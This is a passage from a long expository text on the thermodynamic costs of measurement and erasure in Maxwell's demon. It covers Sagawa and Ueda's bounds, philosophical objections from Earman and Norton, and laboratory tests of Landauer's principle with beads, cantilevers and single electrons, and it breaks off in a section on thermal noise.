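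## How do the costs of measuring, using and erasing add up?

Szilard and Brillouin argued that the demon must expend energy to measure, while Landauer and Bennett argued that it must expend energy to reset its memory. Both sides usually assumed a perfect record, kept in a memory whose states all take up the same amount of room. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, dropped both assumptions and calculated the least work that each step needs. They found no minimum for measuring alone or erasing alone that holds for every memory, but they did find one for the sum of the two, which depends only on how much the record reveals about the thing measured.

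### The value of a noisy record

A year earlier, Sagawa and Ueda had proved a limit on the work that a demon can gain by using a record:

W_gain ≤ −ΔF_S + kT I

Here ΔF_S is the change in the measured system's free energy, and I is the mutual information between the system and the record, in nats. Without a record, I is zero and the most work anyone can extract is the fall in free energy, as in ordinary thermodynamics. A record raises that limit by kTI.

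*The thermodynamic cost of measurements* (Granger and Kantz, 2011) gives a short derivation for a system that starts in equilibrium. Let p(x) be the equilibrium probability of state x, and p(x|y) its probability for someone who has read y on an instrument. For this person the system is no longer in equilibrium, and its slow return to p(x) can yield work of up to kT Σ p(x|y) ln[p(x|y)/p(x)]. The average of this maximum over all possible readings is exactly kTI.

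Suppose the demon in Szilard's engine has an instrument that shows the wrong half of the cylinder one time in ten. Its readings carry 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats, of mutual information about the molecule. The demon does best to stop the partition when the side the instrument picked fills 90 per cent of the cylinder, and then remove it. Letting the partition travel to the end would take unlimited work after a wrong reading, because the molecule would be squeezed into zero volume. If the reading was right, the gas has expanded from 0.5 of the cylinder to 0.9 and done 0.588 kT of work. If it was wrong, the demon has compressed the gas from 0.5 to 0.1, which takes 1.609 kT. The mean gain is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 kT, the most the inequality allows.

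### The work done on the memory

Sagawa and Ueda give the memory a separate set of physical states for each outcome k, with k = 0 as the blank state. Outcome k has probability p_k, and a memory that holds it has free energy F_k. The bounds use three quantities:

- H = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes.
- I is again the mutual information between the system and the record. It can't be negative or exceed H.
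- ΔF = Σ p_k F_k − F_0 is the mean free energy of a written memory minus that of a blank one.

The work needed is then

W_measure ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I)

W_erase ≥ kT H − ΔF

and adding the two gives

W_measure + W_erase ≥ kT I

ΔF drops out of the sum because any free energy that measurement puts into the memory becomes available again during erasure. H − I is the part of the record that is only noise. A memory can do work as it takes in noise, just as a gas does work as it expands, so noise reduces the work needed to measure. Erasure then has to remove all of H, including the noise.

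Both bounds come from counting entropy. Before the measurement, the system, the memory and the bath are independent, so their entropies add up, and the interaction can't reduce the total. Afterwards the total has three parts: the entropy H of the outcome, the entropy of the system given the outcome, and the entropy of the memory and bath given the outcome. The second part is lower than the system's initial entropy by I, so the third can be lower than the initial entropy of the memory and bath by at most H − I.

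During erasure, the memory and bath evolve on their own and their joint entropy stays the same. At the start, H nats of this entropy are uncertainty about which outcome the memory holds. At the end only one outcome is possible, so those H nats must have turned into other disorder in the memory or the bath. To get from entropy to work, Sagawa and Ueda assume that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium, and that the memory does too within whichever set of states it occupies. An equilibrium state has the highest entropy possible for its mean energy, so changing the entropy by a given amount requires a minimum amount of work. The proof is complete for classical systems, but for quantum systems it needs an extra assumption about the state that the measurement leaves behind.

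If the two outcomes are equally likely and the memory's states all have the same free energy, the limits in units of kT are:

| Chance of a wrong record | Least work to measure | Least work to erase | Least total | Most work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | −0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is Bennett's demon. In the other rows, measuring can yield work, by running Myrvold's procedure for erasing a biased bit backwards. Suppose the memory is a molecule in a cylinder, and the record starts out perfect, with the molecule in the correct half. While the measured system is still there to control the process, the molecule expands into the whole cylinder against a piston, which yields 0.693 kT. The partition is then put back so that the correct side has 90 per cent of the volume. Sliding it to the middle takes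 0.368 kT of work on average, which leaves a gain of 0.325 kT and a record that is wrong one time in ten.

Few instruments introduce errors in such a controlled way. If the errors arise without doing any work, the demon must still use 0.693 kT of work to erase a record that let it extract at most 0.368 kT. An ordinary noisy demon therefore uses more work than it extracts, even though the inequalities allow a noisy demon to extract as much as it uses.

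### A memory that costs nothing to erase

Sagawa and Ueda illustrate their bounds with a perfect record in a lopsided memory. A single molecule sits in a box with a partition, and the left part, which represents 0 and also serves as the blank state, takes up four fifths of the volume. The outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely. To erase the record, an operator does the following:

1. Slowly move the partition to the middle. A molecule on the left goes from 0.8 of the box to 0.5, which takes 0.470 kT of work. A molecule on the right goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and does 0.916 kT. On average the operator gains 0.223 kT.
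2. Pull out the partition, which takes no work.
3. Compress the gas into the left four fifths of the box, which takes 0.223 kT.

The total is zero, and the work is done during the measurement instead. If the outcome is 0, the memory stays as it is. If it is 1, the molecule has to move from the larger left part to the smaller right part. Expanding into the whole box yields 0.223 kT of work and compressing into the right fifth takes 1.609 kT, so the move takes 1.386 kT. The outcome is 1 half the time, so measuring takes 0.693 kT on average, or kT ln 2.

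Other proportions divide the same total differently (again in units of kT):

| Share of the box for the blank state | Work to measure | Work to erase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 1.099 | −0.405 | 0.693 |

The minimum work applies to the whole cycle, and the design of the demon's memory determines how that work is divided between measuring and erasing. In a memory with equal states, such as Landauer's double well, the work is needed for erasing, as Landauer and Bennett argued. If the blank state takes up 80 per cent of the memory, measuring requires the work instead, as Szilard and Brillouin thought.

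The operator does kT ln 2 of work to measure with the lopsided memory, but this supports Brillouin less than it may seem to, because doing work does not necessarily create entropy. Every step is slow and reversible, so the bath gains k ln 2 of entropy and the system and memory together lose exactly that much. Bennett's claim that a measurement need not create entropy still holds.

Landauer's principle, read as a statement about heat, fails for this memory, because erasing a random bit gives off no heat on average. Sagawa and Ueda conclude that the principle breaks down for lopsided memories. It does hold if it counts the entropy of the memory's own states as well as that of the bath, as Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005) do in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*. Resetting a 0 in the lopsided box gives off 0.693 kT of heat and leaves the molecule with as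 much room as before. Resetting a 1 absorbs 0.693 kT of heat but gives the molecule four times as much room, which raises its entropy by 1.386k. Either way, total entropy rises by 0.693k, or k ln 2. The bit's disorder remains after the erasure as extra room for the molecule.

### Instruments that have to be quick

Granger and Kantz conclude instead that measuring dissipates work in addition to the work that erasing dissipates. Their instrument is a small thermal system with two energy levels, one for each reading. The measured system determines which level is lower, but thermal agitation sometimes puts the instrument in the upper one, causing errors. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the gap between the levels has to be kT ln 9, or about 2.2 kT.

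The instrument's two levels start out equal. When it contacts the system, they jump to new values, and the instrument settles into equilibrium almost at once. After the reading, the levels jump back to being equal. The sudden contact dissipates 0.511 kT on average and the sudden separation dissipates 0.368 kT, for a total of 0.879 kT. If the instrument is instead left as it is until the next measurement, the average dissipation is still 0.879 kT, because the levels are already right half the time and have to swap the other half.

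More accurate instruments need a wider gap between the levels, so they dissipate more, while the information they provide levels off:

| Error rate | Most work gained | Sagawa and Ueda's least total | Work used by Granger and Kantz's instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.368 kT | 0.368 kT | 0.88 kT |
| 1% | 0.637 kT | 0.637 kT | 2.25 kT |
| 0.1% | 0.685 kT | 0.685 kT | 3.45 kT |

The two results are compatible, since Sagawa and Ueda give a minimum and this instrument uses more. The excess comes from assuming that the contact is turned on suddenly. In Granger and Kantz's formulas, the separation takes work equal to kTI minus the change in the instrument's free energy. Turning the contact on slowly would take work equal to just that change, so the total would be kTI, Sagawa and Ueda's minimum.

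Granger and Kantz think the system itself must drive a measuring device, with nothing in between, so they call the slow process that Bennett describes "recording" and reserve "measurement" for the quick one. A slow process is also useless if the system changes before the process is complete. By the time a slow instrument has registered where a particle in water is, the particle has drifted away.

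This objection doesn't apply to Szilard's engine, because the partition holds the molecule in one half for as long as the demon likes. An operator who doesn't know where the molecule is can still strengthen the contact gradually, as Bennett's operator does by moving a magnet. Granger and Kantz's result is therefore limited to one kind of instrument measuring something that nobody can hold still, and doesn't show that all measurement dissipates. Outside thought experiments, though, measuring something that can't be held still is probably the more common situation.

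In *Differential Landauer's principle* (2013), the same two physicists agree that recording a symbol that a source has already emitted need not create any entropy. Erasing the record does create entropy, at least as fast as the memory loses its correlation with the original symbol. Suppose someone stops erasing a random bit when it can still be read correctly nine times in ten. The mutual information has dropped from 0.693 to 0.368 nats, so the process has already created at least 0.325k of entropy. (Like Norton, they take the entropy of a stored bit to be the average over its possible values, so for them erasure creates this entropy rather than just moving it.) If the memory's states overlapped from the start and stored the symbol imperfectly, the minimum is lower because there is less correlation to lose.

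### Earman and Norton's dilemma

Subtracting the minimum work its memory requires from the maximum work the demon can extract leaves at most −ΔF_S of net work, which is zero over a full cycle. Earman and Norton deny that any argument of this kind can explain why the demon fails, and they generalize their objection to Brillouin's principle into a dilemma. If the argument assumes that the second law applies to the demon, it is "sound" but adds nothing fundamental to the law. A "profound" argument that avoids this assumption needs a new principle connecting information with entropy, and nobody has given compelling independent reasons to accept one.

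Bennett conceded most of this in 2003. He agreed that Landauer's principle seems "both unnecessary and insufficient" for ruling out the demon, and defended only its value in teaching. Norton doubts even that, because Bennett wants to correct the belief that every act of information processing requires energy of order kT, and Norton thinks this belief is true once thermal noise is taken into account.

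Short and colleagues choose the sound option openly. They assume the second law and derive Landauer's principle from it, taking care over what it means for a machine to reset a bit. One fixed procedure has to take each physical state that represents an input to the state that represents the right output. Nobody outside may watch the machine and change the procedure halfway. Their proof runs Szilard's engine with such a machine as the demon's memory:

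1. A partition divides the cylinder into fractions q₀ and q₁.
2. The molecule's position sets the memory to 0 or 1, reversibly.
3. The memory's state determines which way the gas expands, and the gas does work of −kT ln q₀ or −kT ln q₁.
4. The machine resets the memory, creating entropy S₀ if it held 0 and S₁ if it held 1.

If the engine isn't to turn heat into work, then

q₀S₀ + q₁S₁ ≥ −k(q₀ ln q₀ + q₁ ln q₁)

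wherever the partition goes, and this amounts to exp(−S₀/k) + exp(−S₁/k) ≤ 1. This is the condition that Szilard found for measurement and Myrvold for erasure. Szilard assumed a free reset, so the whole amount fell on the measurement, while Short and colleagues assume a free measurement, so it falls on the reset. The second law is equally happy with either, which is just what the lopsided memory would lead one to expect.

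Norton objected in 2011 that the steps this proof relies on are enough alone to break the second law, so the proof starts from inconsistent assumptions. If a machine can detect a molecule and act on the result, it should also be able to detect the molecule in its own memory and shift it to the left if it is on the right. That would reset the memory without dissipation. Ladyman and Robertson reply in *Landauer Defended* (2013) that one bit can't both control an operation and undergo it. Whatever does the shifting, even a robot, must hold its own copy of the bit while it works. It therefore clears one copy using another, which everyone agrees can be done without dissipation, but the robot's copy still needs resetting. Earman and Norton's two-program demon had the same problem, because its place in the program was a second copy of the record.

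In another of Norton's schemes, the machine checks the memory and, if the molecule is on the right, takes the partition out, puts it back and checks again. After ten tries the molecule is on the left with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Ladyman and Robertson answer that a procedure that may fail isn't a reset, which seems a weak reply when the chance of failure can be made as small as one likes. But their main objection also defeats this scheme. The machine has to record the result of each check in a register to determine whether to go on, and that register has to be blank again at the end.

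The defence shows that the proof doesn't undermine itself. It gives the second law no new support, and wasn't meant to. In *Going Round in Circles* (2014), Ladyman and Robertson explain that if the second law holds, then either Landauer's principle is true or at least one step in the cycle is impossible. Norton argues that a step is impossible, because thermal noise rules out reversible steps at this scale.

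### Ruling out the demon by volume alone

Norton also came to think that the debate, including his own part in it, had missed an easier argument. *Maxwell's Demon Does Not Compute* (Norton, 2015) uses Liouville's theorem to rule out the demon, without relying on information, memory or even entropy. Many proposed demons, such as Smoluchowski's trapdoor, have no obvious memory to erase, so an argument about erasure doesn't apply to them.

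Norton, in *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon*, sets the argument out in volumes. A gas has a phase space of total volume V, and its equilibrium states fill all but a tiny fraction α of it. A working demon has to take the gas from equilibrium to some state outside equilibrium, such as hot on one side and cold on the other, and leave it there. It must succeed for all but a small fraction β of the equilibrium microstates, and must itself end in the state it began in, with volume v. The demon and the gas together would then go from a volume of

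v(1 − α)(1 − β)V

to one of at most vαV. For an isolated system under the ordinary laws of mechanics, Liouville's theorem forbids any shrinkage at all.

In all but about two billionths of the possible arrangements of a mole of gas, the fraction of molecules in the left half of the container is within four trillionths of one half. A demon that could push the gas out of that range 99 per cent of the time would compress phase space by a factor of about 500 million. Norton also gives a quantum version, in which the number of independent quantum states replaces phase-space volume.

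The weak point is the condition that the demon must end in the state it started in. Norton notes that the philosopher David Albert drops this condition and concludes that a demon can lower a gas's entropy without breaking Liouville's theorem if it ends in different states on different runs. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker also hold that the theorem restricts the demon without ruling it out, and *What Chains Does Liouville's Theorem Put on Maxwell's Demon?* goes further and argues that the restrictions are even looser on the usual definition of entropy. Norton answers that the demon would have to amplify a microscopic difference into a large one, which may create more entropy than the demon removes from the gas. But a demon that ends in different states on different runs is one that keeps its records, and nobody on Bennett's side denies that such a demon can lower a gas's entropy until its blank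 memory runs out.

Norton says this argument avoids the circularity of the others because he never assumes the second law. That seems right, but Sagawa and Ueda can claim nearly the same. They too rely on the laws of motion, under which the total entropy can't fall, and on a bath that starts in equilibrium. Norton considers analyses like theirs sound but unoriginal, because they use standard results in thermal physics that are equivalent to the second law. But his own premise that equilibrium fills almost all of phase space is a standard result of the same kind.

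### What the inequalities add to the second law

Sagawa and Ueda's inequalities are useful even if Earman and Norton are right that they are only consequences of known physics. The maximum efficiency of a steam engine also follows from the second law, and it is still worth knowing. Norton's volume argument shows that a demon can't make a net gain over a complete cycle, but it doesn't quantify the value of a reading that is wrong one time in ten, or the work needed by an agent that has measured something and not yet erased the record. The inequalities do both, using quantities that experimenters can measure one step at a time.

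Measuring and erasing a record together take at least kTI of work, even if the agent never uses the record, while using it yields at most kTI. Suppose a demon measures which eighth of the cylinder the molecule is in, but its engine only uses which half. The record contains 2.079 nats, so measuring and erasing it takes at least 2.079 kT, and the engine returns 0.693 kT. To avoid the loss, the demon would have to measure less, or use the molecule's position to reset the extra bits before the molecule moves.

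## Have these costs been measured in the laboratory?

Since 2010, experimenters have measured the work needed to erase a bit and the work that a record can yield. In most cases they counted only the work and heat of the particle or electron that carried the bit, and left out the equipment controlling it.

For fifty years after Landauer's paper, nobody tested his limit, because kT ln 2 at room temperature is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) credits the physicist Ken Sekimoto with a way to measure such small energies without a thermometer. Anyone who knows the force on a particle at each moment and tracks its motion can calculate the work and heat. For example, a force of 10⁻¹⁴ newtons that moves a bead by 0.9 micrometres does 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, or about 2 kT.

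### A bead in two wells of light

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues built Landauer's double well with a laser. Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. The laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two wells 0.9 micrometres apart. With the laser at 48 milliwatts, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would cross it about once in 3,000 seconds. At 15 milliwatts, the barrier was 2.2 kT high.

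To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier over one second. They then moved the cell of water past the laser faster and faster, so that the drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They knew where the bead started each time, but they did not use this in the procedure, and they averaged over runs from both wells.

The mean heat fell towards kT ln 2 as the push got longer. Some single runs gave off less than the limit or even absorbed heat, which the second law allows. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) gave a fuller account in *Information and thermodynamics*. They put the error on each mean at ±0.15 kT and estimated a mean heat of 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure.

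The experiment had two weaknesses. At least 5 per cent of erasures failed, partly because the bead could hop back before the barrier was high again. The 0.72 kT therefore comes only from runs in which the push left the bead in the chosen well. In one set of runs with a 40-second push, about 80 per cent succeeded, and the mean heat over all the runs was 0.26 kT, still above the limit of 0.19 kT for an erasure that fails one time in five. The experimenters also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of Landauer's limit.

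The same data support the condition that Szilard found for measurement and Myrvold for erasure, exp(−D₀/kT) + exp(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1, where D₀ and D₁ are the mean heats from the two starting wells. For each well, Bérut and colleagues averaged exp(−W/kT) over the runs, where W is the work done in one run. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so if the two averages add up to 1, the mean heats must satisfy the condition. They added up to about 1 at every speed. In simulations of a 5-second push, the averages were 0.17 for a bead that had to change wells and 0.86 for one that did not. For a 30-second push, they were 0.45 and 0.59.

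### Erasing with and without a tilt

Jun and colleagues used feedback to create a virtual double well for a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across. A camera photographed the particle every 10 milliseconds, a computer calculated the force that a double well would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied that force. This let the experimenters make the barrier between the wells 13 kT high, so the particle always ended up in the chosen well.

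They ran two versions of the procedure. In one, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. In the other, they left out the tilt, so the particle ended up in either well at random, leaving two possible states. For infinitely slow operation, they estimated 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work with the tilt and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT without it. Nearly all of the work therefore goes into reducing two possible states to one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result from an electrical experiment, in which moving charge through a resistor dissipated much less than kT ln 2 as long as it erased no known information.

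### Unequal wells

Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, used a feedback trap to build the lopsided memory that Sagawa and Ueda had analysed. They started a bead in each well equally often. They then shrank the larger well to match the smaller one, erased the bit in the usual way, and restored the larger well. When one well was twice as large as the other, resetting the bit to the larger well took 0.25 ± 0.07 kT of work in the slow limit, compared with 0.72 ± 0.08 kT for equal wells. Sagawa and Ueda's formula gives 0.35 kT for the unequal wells, before a small correction for the trap's time step. Resetting to the smaller well took more than kT ln 2. These results support the theory's account of erasure, but the experiment did not include the measurement, to which the theory assigns the other 0.35 kT.

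Gavrilov and Bechhoefer had first tried lowering the barrier while the wells were still unequal. That took more work, however slowly they did it. The bead started in each well half the time, but once it was free to roam it spent two thirds of its time in the larger well, so its distribution changed irreversibly. The extra work is the mismatch cost that Kolchinsky and Wolpert described. Their formula gives 0.06 kT for wells in a ratio of two to one, and 0.14 kT for three to one.

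The better procedure bears on Norton's later objection to Myrvold that fitting an erasure to the odds would need different apparatus for each starting position. It used a single schedule to fit the wells to the odds, whichever well held the bead. The trap's computer tracked the bead throughout, but only to calculate the force that a real well would exert. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017) also supports using −k Σ p ln p for a memory out of equilibrium.

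### A faster memory

The most precise of these tests used a tiny silicon cantilever, a strip fixed at one end that vibrates 1,270 times a second. Dago, Pereda and colleagues measured its bending with a laser interferometer (*Information and thermodynamics*, 2021). Whenever the strip crossed the midpoint, a circuit reversed a small voltage, which pulled the strip towards a well on the side it had just entered.

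To erase the bit, they brought the two wells together over 200 milliseconds until they merged, then moved the single well to the left over another 200 milliseconds. All 2,000 runs succeeded. Merging the wells took 0.702 ± 0.006 kT of work on average, and moving the merged well took 0 ± 0.008 kT. The heat, which they calculated separately, was 0.68 ± 0.03 kT. This table compares the results for slow erasure, in units of kT:

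| Experiment | Operation | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Erasing, equal wells | 0.693 | 0.72 |
| Jun and colleagues | Erasing, equal wells | 0.693 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Jun and colleagues | Same handling, no erasure | 0 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Gavrilov and Bechhoefer | Erasing to a well twice as large | 0.35 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Dago and colleagues | Erasing, equal wells | 0.693 | 0.695 ± 0.012 |

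Each result is within two standard errors of the prediction, except the one for unequal wells, where the prediction omits the small correction. Dago and colleagues estimated their last figure from runs at many speeds. They could erase a bit in 100 milliseconds with 10 per cent more work than the limit, while the bead in water had needed about 30 seconds to come near the limit.

### The cost of hurrying

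In all these experiments, the excess over the limit falls roughly in proportion to one over the duration. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how small it can be for a particle that moves through a fluid with strong friction, if the experimenter can give the wells any shape at any time. For a symmetric memory that starts in equilibrium, the least average work W for complete erasure in a time τ satisfies

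ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's initial position, which is large if the wells are far apart, and D is its diffusion coefficient, which is large if the particle moves easily through the fluid. The excess comes from drag and, as with Bennett's moving magnet, is proportional to d²/τ for a particle that moves a distance d in a time τ. A slow erasure carries the particle from the middle of one well to the middle of the other. In a very fast erasure, the excess is smallest if the particle is pushed just past the midpoint and left to settle afterwards. This halves the distance and so cuts the excess to a quarter, which is why the two bounds differ by a factor of four.

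The experimenters used simpler procedures than the best possible one. Jun and colleagues exceeded Landauer's limit by 3.1 times the minimum excess for slow erasure, and Bérut and colleagues by 5.7 times. In Jun and colleagues' trap, a 30-second erasure took about 0.68 kT more than the limit, while the best possible procedure would have taken about 0.22 kT more. Proesmans and colleagues acknowledge that real equipment could only approximate the best procedure, because that procedure requires sudden jumps in the shape of the wells.

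The cantilever has much less friction, but this lets a quick erasure warm the memory itself, as Dago and Bellon (2021) found in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*. Merging the wells is like compressing a gas, which gets hotter and harder to compress if the compression is too quick for the heat to escape. With each of the two ramps lasting 5 milliseconds, their fitted formula gives about 1.2 kT. The warming is limited, however, so for a memory that exchanges almost no heat during the erasure, the work of merging the wells levels off at kT, compared with 0.693 kT when the merging is slow.

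### Turning a record into work

Two years before the first test of erasure, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, used information to make a particle climb. The particle was a pair of joined plastic beads, pinned to a glass plate by a molecule but free to rotate. Electric fields created the equivalent of a spiral staircase, which the beads would normally drift down. Every 44 milliseconds, a camera checked whether thermal motion had carried the beads into a chosen range of angles. If it had, a computer switched the fields to block the way back. Otherwise, it left them unchanged.

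When the switch came within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed. When the delay was long, they drifted down, because the record no longer matched their position. At the shortest delay, the beads were in the chosen range 5.9 per cent of the time, so each check gave 0.22 nats of information. On average, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per check than the work done on them, which is 28 per cent of the maximum Sagawa and Ueda's inequality allows.

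Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came closer to the maximum. Two small metal islands took the place of the halves of Szilard's cylinder, with one extra electron that could tunnel between them. The whole device was at about 0.1 kelvin. Each cycle went like this:

1. The electron is equally likely to be on either island, and a sensitive electrometer detects which.
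2. A quick change of voltage makes it harder for the electron to leave that island.
3. The voltage slowly returns to its starting value. Thermal motion sometimes carries the electron to the other island, and the energy for this comes from the surroundings as heat.

Over 2,944 cycles, the engine yielded on average 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle. The cycles in which the voltage trapped the electron correctly yielded about 0.9 kT ln 2. Without any measurement, half the cycles would have gone wrong, and the engine would have consumed an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle. These figures imply that about 3 per cent of the actual cycles went wrong. A record with that many errors allows at most roughly 0.8 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, so the engine came close to the limit.

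An engine can also store energy using much noisier records if it allows for the noise. In *Bayesian Information Engine that Optimally Exploits Noisy Measurements*, Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2022) held a heavy bead in an optical trap and raised the trap whenever the bead seemed to have jumped upwards, which stored energy against gravity. When they treated each reading as exact, they often raised the trap at the wrong moment, and above some noise level the engine stored no energy. They then estimated the bead's position by combining each reading with earlier ones and with what they knew about the bead's motion. With this rule the engine stored energy at every noise level. The demon with an unreliable gauge allowed for noise in a similar way when it stopped the partition short of the end of the cylinder.

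Physicists have also built quantum versions, including the one in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026).

### An erasure that seems to beat the limit

Dago and Bellon (2026) report in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* that they erased a bit with 0.53 ± 0.005 kT of work by changing one detail of the cantilever experiment. The erasure released 0.54 ± 0.02 kT of heat, or 78 per cent of Landauer's limit.

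In the original version, the circuit switches wells as soon as the cantilever crosses the midpoint. In the new one, it switches only after the cantilever has gone 0.17 units further, where one unit is the typical size of its thermal motion, about a nanometre. By then the cantilever is higher up the side of its old well, and the switch puts it at a lower energy in the new one. If the centres of the wells are 0.75 units from the midpoint, each late switch removes 2 × 0.75 × 0.17 kT, or about 0.26 kT. Many such crossings cool the cantilever below the temperature of the surrounding air, and a colder memory takes less work to erase. Switching early has the opposite effect: when the circuit switched 0.10 units before the midpoint, erasing took about 0.9 kT, 30 per cent more than the limit.

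This doesn't break the second law, because the circuit acts as a demon. Near the midpoint, the cantilever's position alone doesn't determine which well the circuit should apply, so the circuit has to store which side the cantilever came from. Dago and Bellon measured the work done on the cantilever, but not the work needed to clear that memory. By Sagawa and Ueda's inequality, saving 0.15 kT requires at least 0.15 nats of information.

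Dago and Bellon illustrate this with an extreme case. If the circuit required a very large overshoot before switching, the cantilever would never trigger a switch, and bringing the wells together would take no measurable work. But the sign of the circuit's voltage would still store the bit. Changing to a single well would then erase the bit from the circuit, which would take at least kT ln 2 of energy. Earman and Norton's two-program demon similarly kept a hidden copy of its record.

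### Cameras, lasers and computers

The equipment in these experiments used vastly more energy than the quantities being tested. In the 2012 experiment, a 25-second push with the laser at 15 milliwatts took about 0.4 joules of light, more than 10²⁰ times kT ln 2. The camera, the computer and the motor that moved the cell used still more. Jun and colleagues leave such devices out because they are irrelevant to the work done on the particle and the heat it gives to the water. That is reasonable for a test of Landauer's limit, which concerns the memory and its surroundings. But Jun and colleagues also conclude that their test answers the threat from Maxwell's demon, which would require counting the energy used by the whole demon. Toyabe and colleagues are more careful and note that the large devices consume energy in order for the beads to gain it.

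Koski and colleagues came closer to a full account of the costs in *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator* (2015). They built the demon as a second single-electron device on the same chip as the system, and observed the system cool while the demon warmed up.

*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) argues that the experiments with trapped particles confirm only that changing the space available to a particle changes its free energy by kT ln 2. It adds that, in practice, putting a barrier in place takes at least several kT of work, which the experimenters did not count. This describes the measurements fairly, but it is a weak objection to Landauer's principle. The principle sets a minimum, so using extra energy for control can't contradict it and can only make it less relevant to real devices.

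The tests don't prove the principle, since measuring a few procedures can't rule out one that releases less heat. The experimenters also rely on standard thermal physics to calculate heat from a particle's motion. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* treats the experiments as extra support for a result that already follows from statistical physics, which seems about right. The experiments show that the limit is a practical target for the memory itself, and that a record can yield roughly as much work as theory predicts.

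The heat measurements can't settle whether erasing a random bit moves entropy, as Bennett holds, or creates it, as Norton holds, because both predict the same heat. Norton also claims that thermal noise makes it impossible to control such small systems without creating much more entropy than k ln 2. To test that, experimenters would have to measure the energy used by the controls and reduce it as far as possible. In these experiments, the controls used far more energy than even Norton's argument requires.

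## Do thermal noise and quantum mechanics rule out the free measurement?

In principle, a demon can record a molecule's position in a blank memory without creating entropy. This assumes that the device moves slowly along its intended path, but at the scale where kT ln 2 matters, every moving part jitters with about that much energy. A real measurement might create entropy because physical law sets a minimum above zero, because the device has to finish the measurement reliably, or because present instruments are wasteful. Norton regards the neglect of thermal noise as the most serious failure in Landauer's and Bennett's work, and his argument is about reliability. Kastner and others look for a minimum set by quantum mechanics.

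### A piston that one molecule can lift

*All Shook Up* (Norton, 2013) begins with the expansion in Szilard's engine. Suppose the cylinder stands upright and the molecule holds up a piston of mass M. At height h, the molecule pushes on the piston with an average force of kT/h, which balances the piston's weight, Mg, at a height of kT/Mg. But even with no molecule underneath, the piston's own thermal motion would keep it at an average height of kT/Mg, with a standard deviation just as large. A piston light enough for one molecule to support therefore fluctuates over its whole range. It will not creep upwards, as the operator expects, when tiny weights are removed one at a time.

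The general argument uses free energy. If a process at constant temperature creates no entropy, and nothing outside drives it, its total free energy F is the same at every stage. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of finding a system at a given stage is proportional to exp(−F/kT), so every stage is equally likely. The system wanders back and forth, and is as likely to be at the start as at the end. To favour the end, the free energy has to fall along the way, which creates entropy:

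ΔS = k ln(W₂/W₁)

Here W₂ is the probability that the step is complete, and W₁ is the probability that a fluctuation has taken the system back to the start. If the system is never anywhere in between, the two add up to 1, which gives these minimum values:

| Chance that the step is complete | Odds | Entropy created |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2:1 | 0.69k |
| 95% | 19:1 | 2.9k |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 6.9k |
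| 99.9999% | about a million to one | 13.8k |

Creating k ln 2 of entropy, the amount in Landauer's principle, gives odds of only 2:1. Most processes need more than the minimum because they spend time at intermediate stages. Norton considers a bead sliding down a tilted wire. If the wire has ten equal segments and the bead must be in the last one 95 per cent of the time, his formula gives 27k instead of the minimum of 2.9k. Cooling the device reduces the heat it gives off but not the entropy it creates.

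None of this matters for large objects. On a level wire one metre long, a molecule with a mass of 100 atomic units moves at about 157 metres per second and is soon equally likely to be anywhere on it. A five-gram bead moving at its typical thermal speed would take 35 years to travel the metre, even if it never turned back. Creating 25k of entropy gives odds of 72 billion to one, and the corresponding heat is only about the thermal energy of ten oxygen molecules.

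A demon with a single one-molecule engine, though, fails regardless of what happens to its memory. Each cycle removes at most 0.69k of entropy from the bath, and completing just one step with 95 per cent reliability creates more than four times as much.

### The keel and the magnet

Bennett proposed a mechanical detector for Szilard's engine, in which a delicately balanced keel carries two pistons, one for each half of the cylinder. When the operator lowers the pistons, the molecule pushes on one of them and tips the keel. Kastner quotes Earman and Norton's objection that a keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly and measure nothing.

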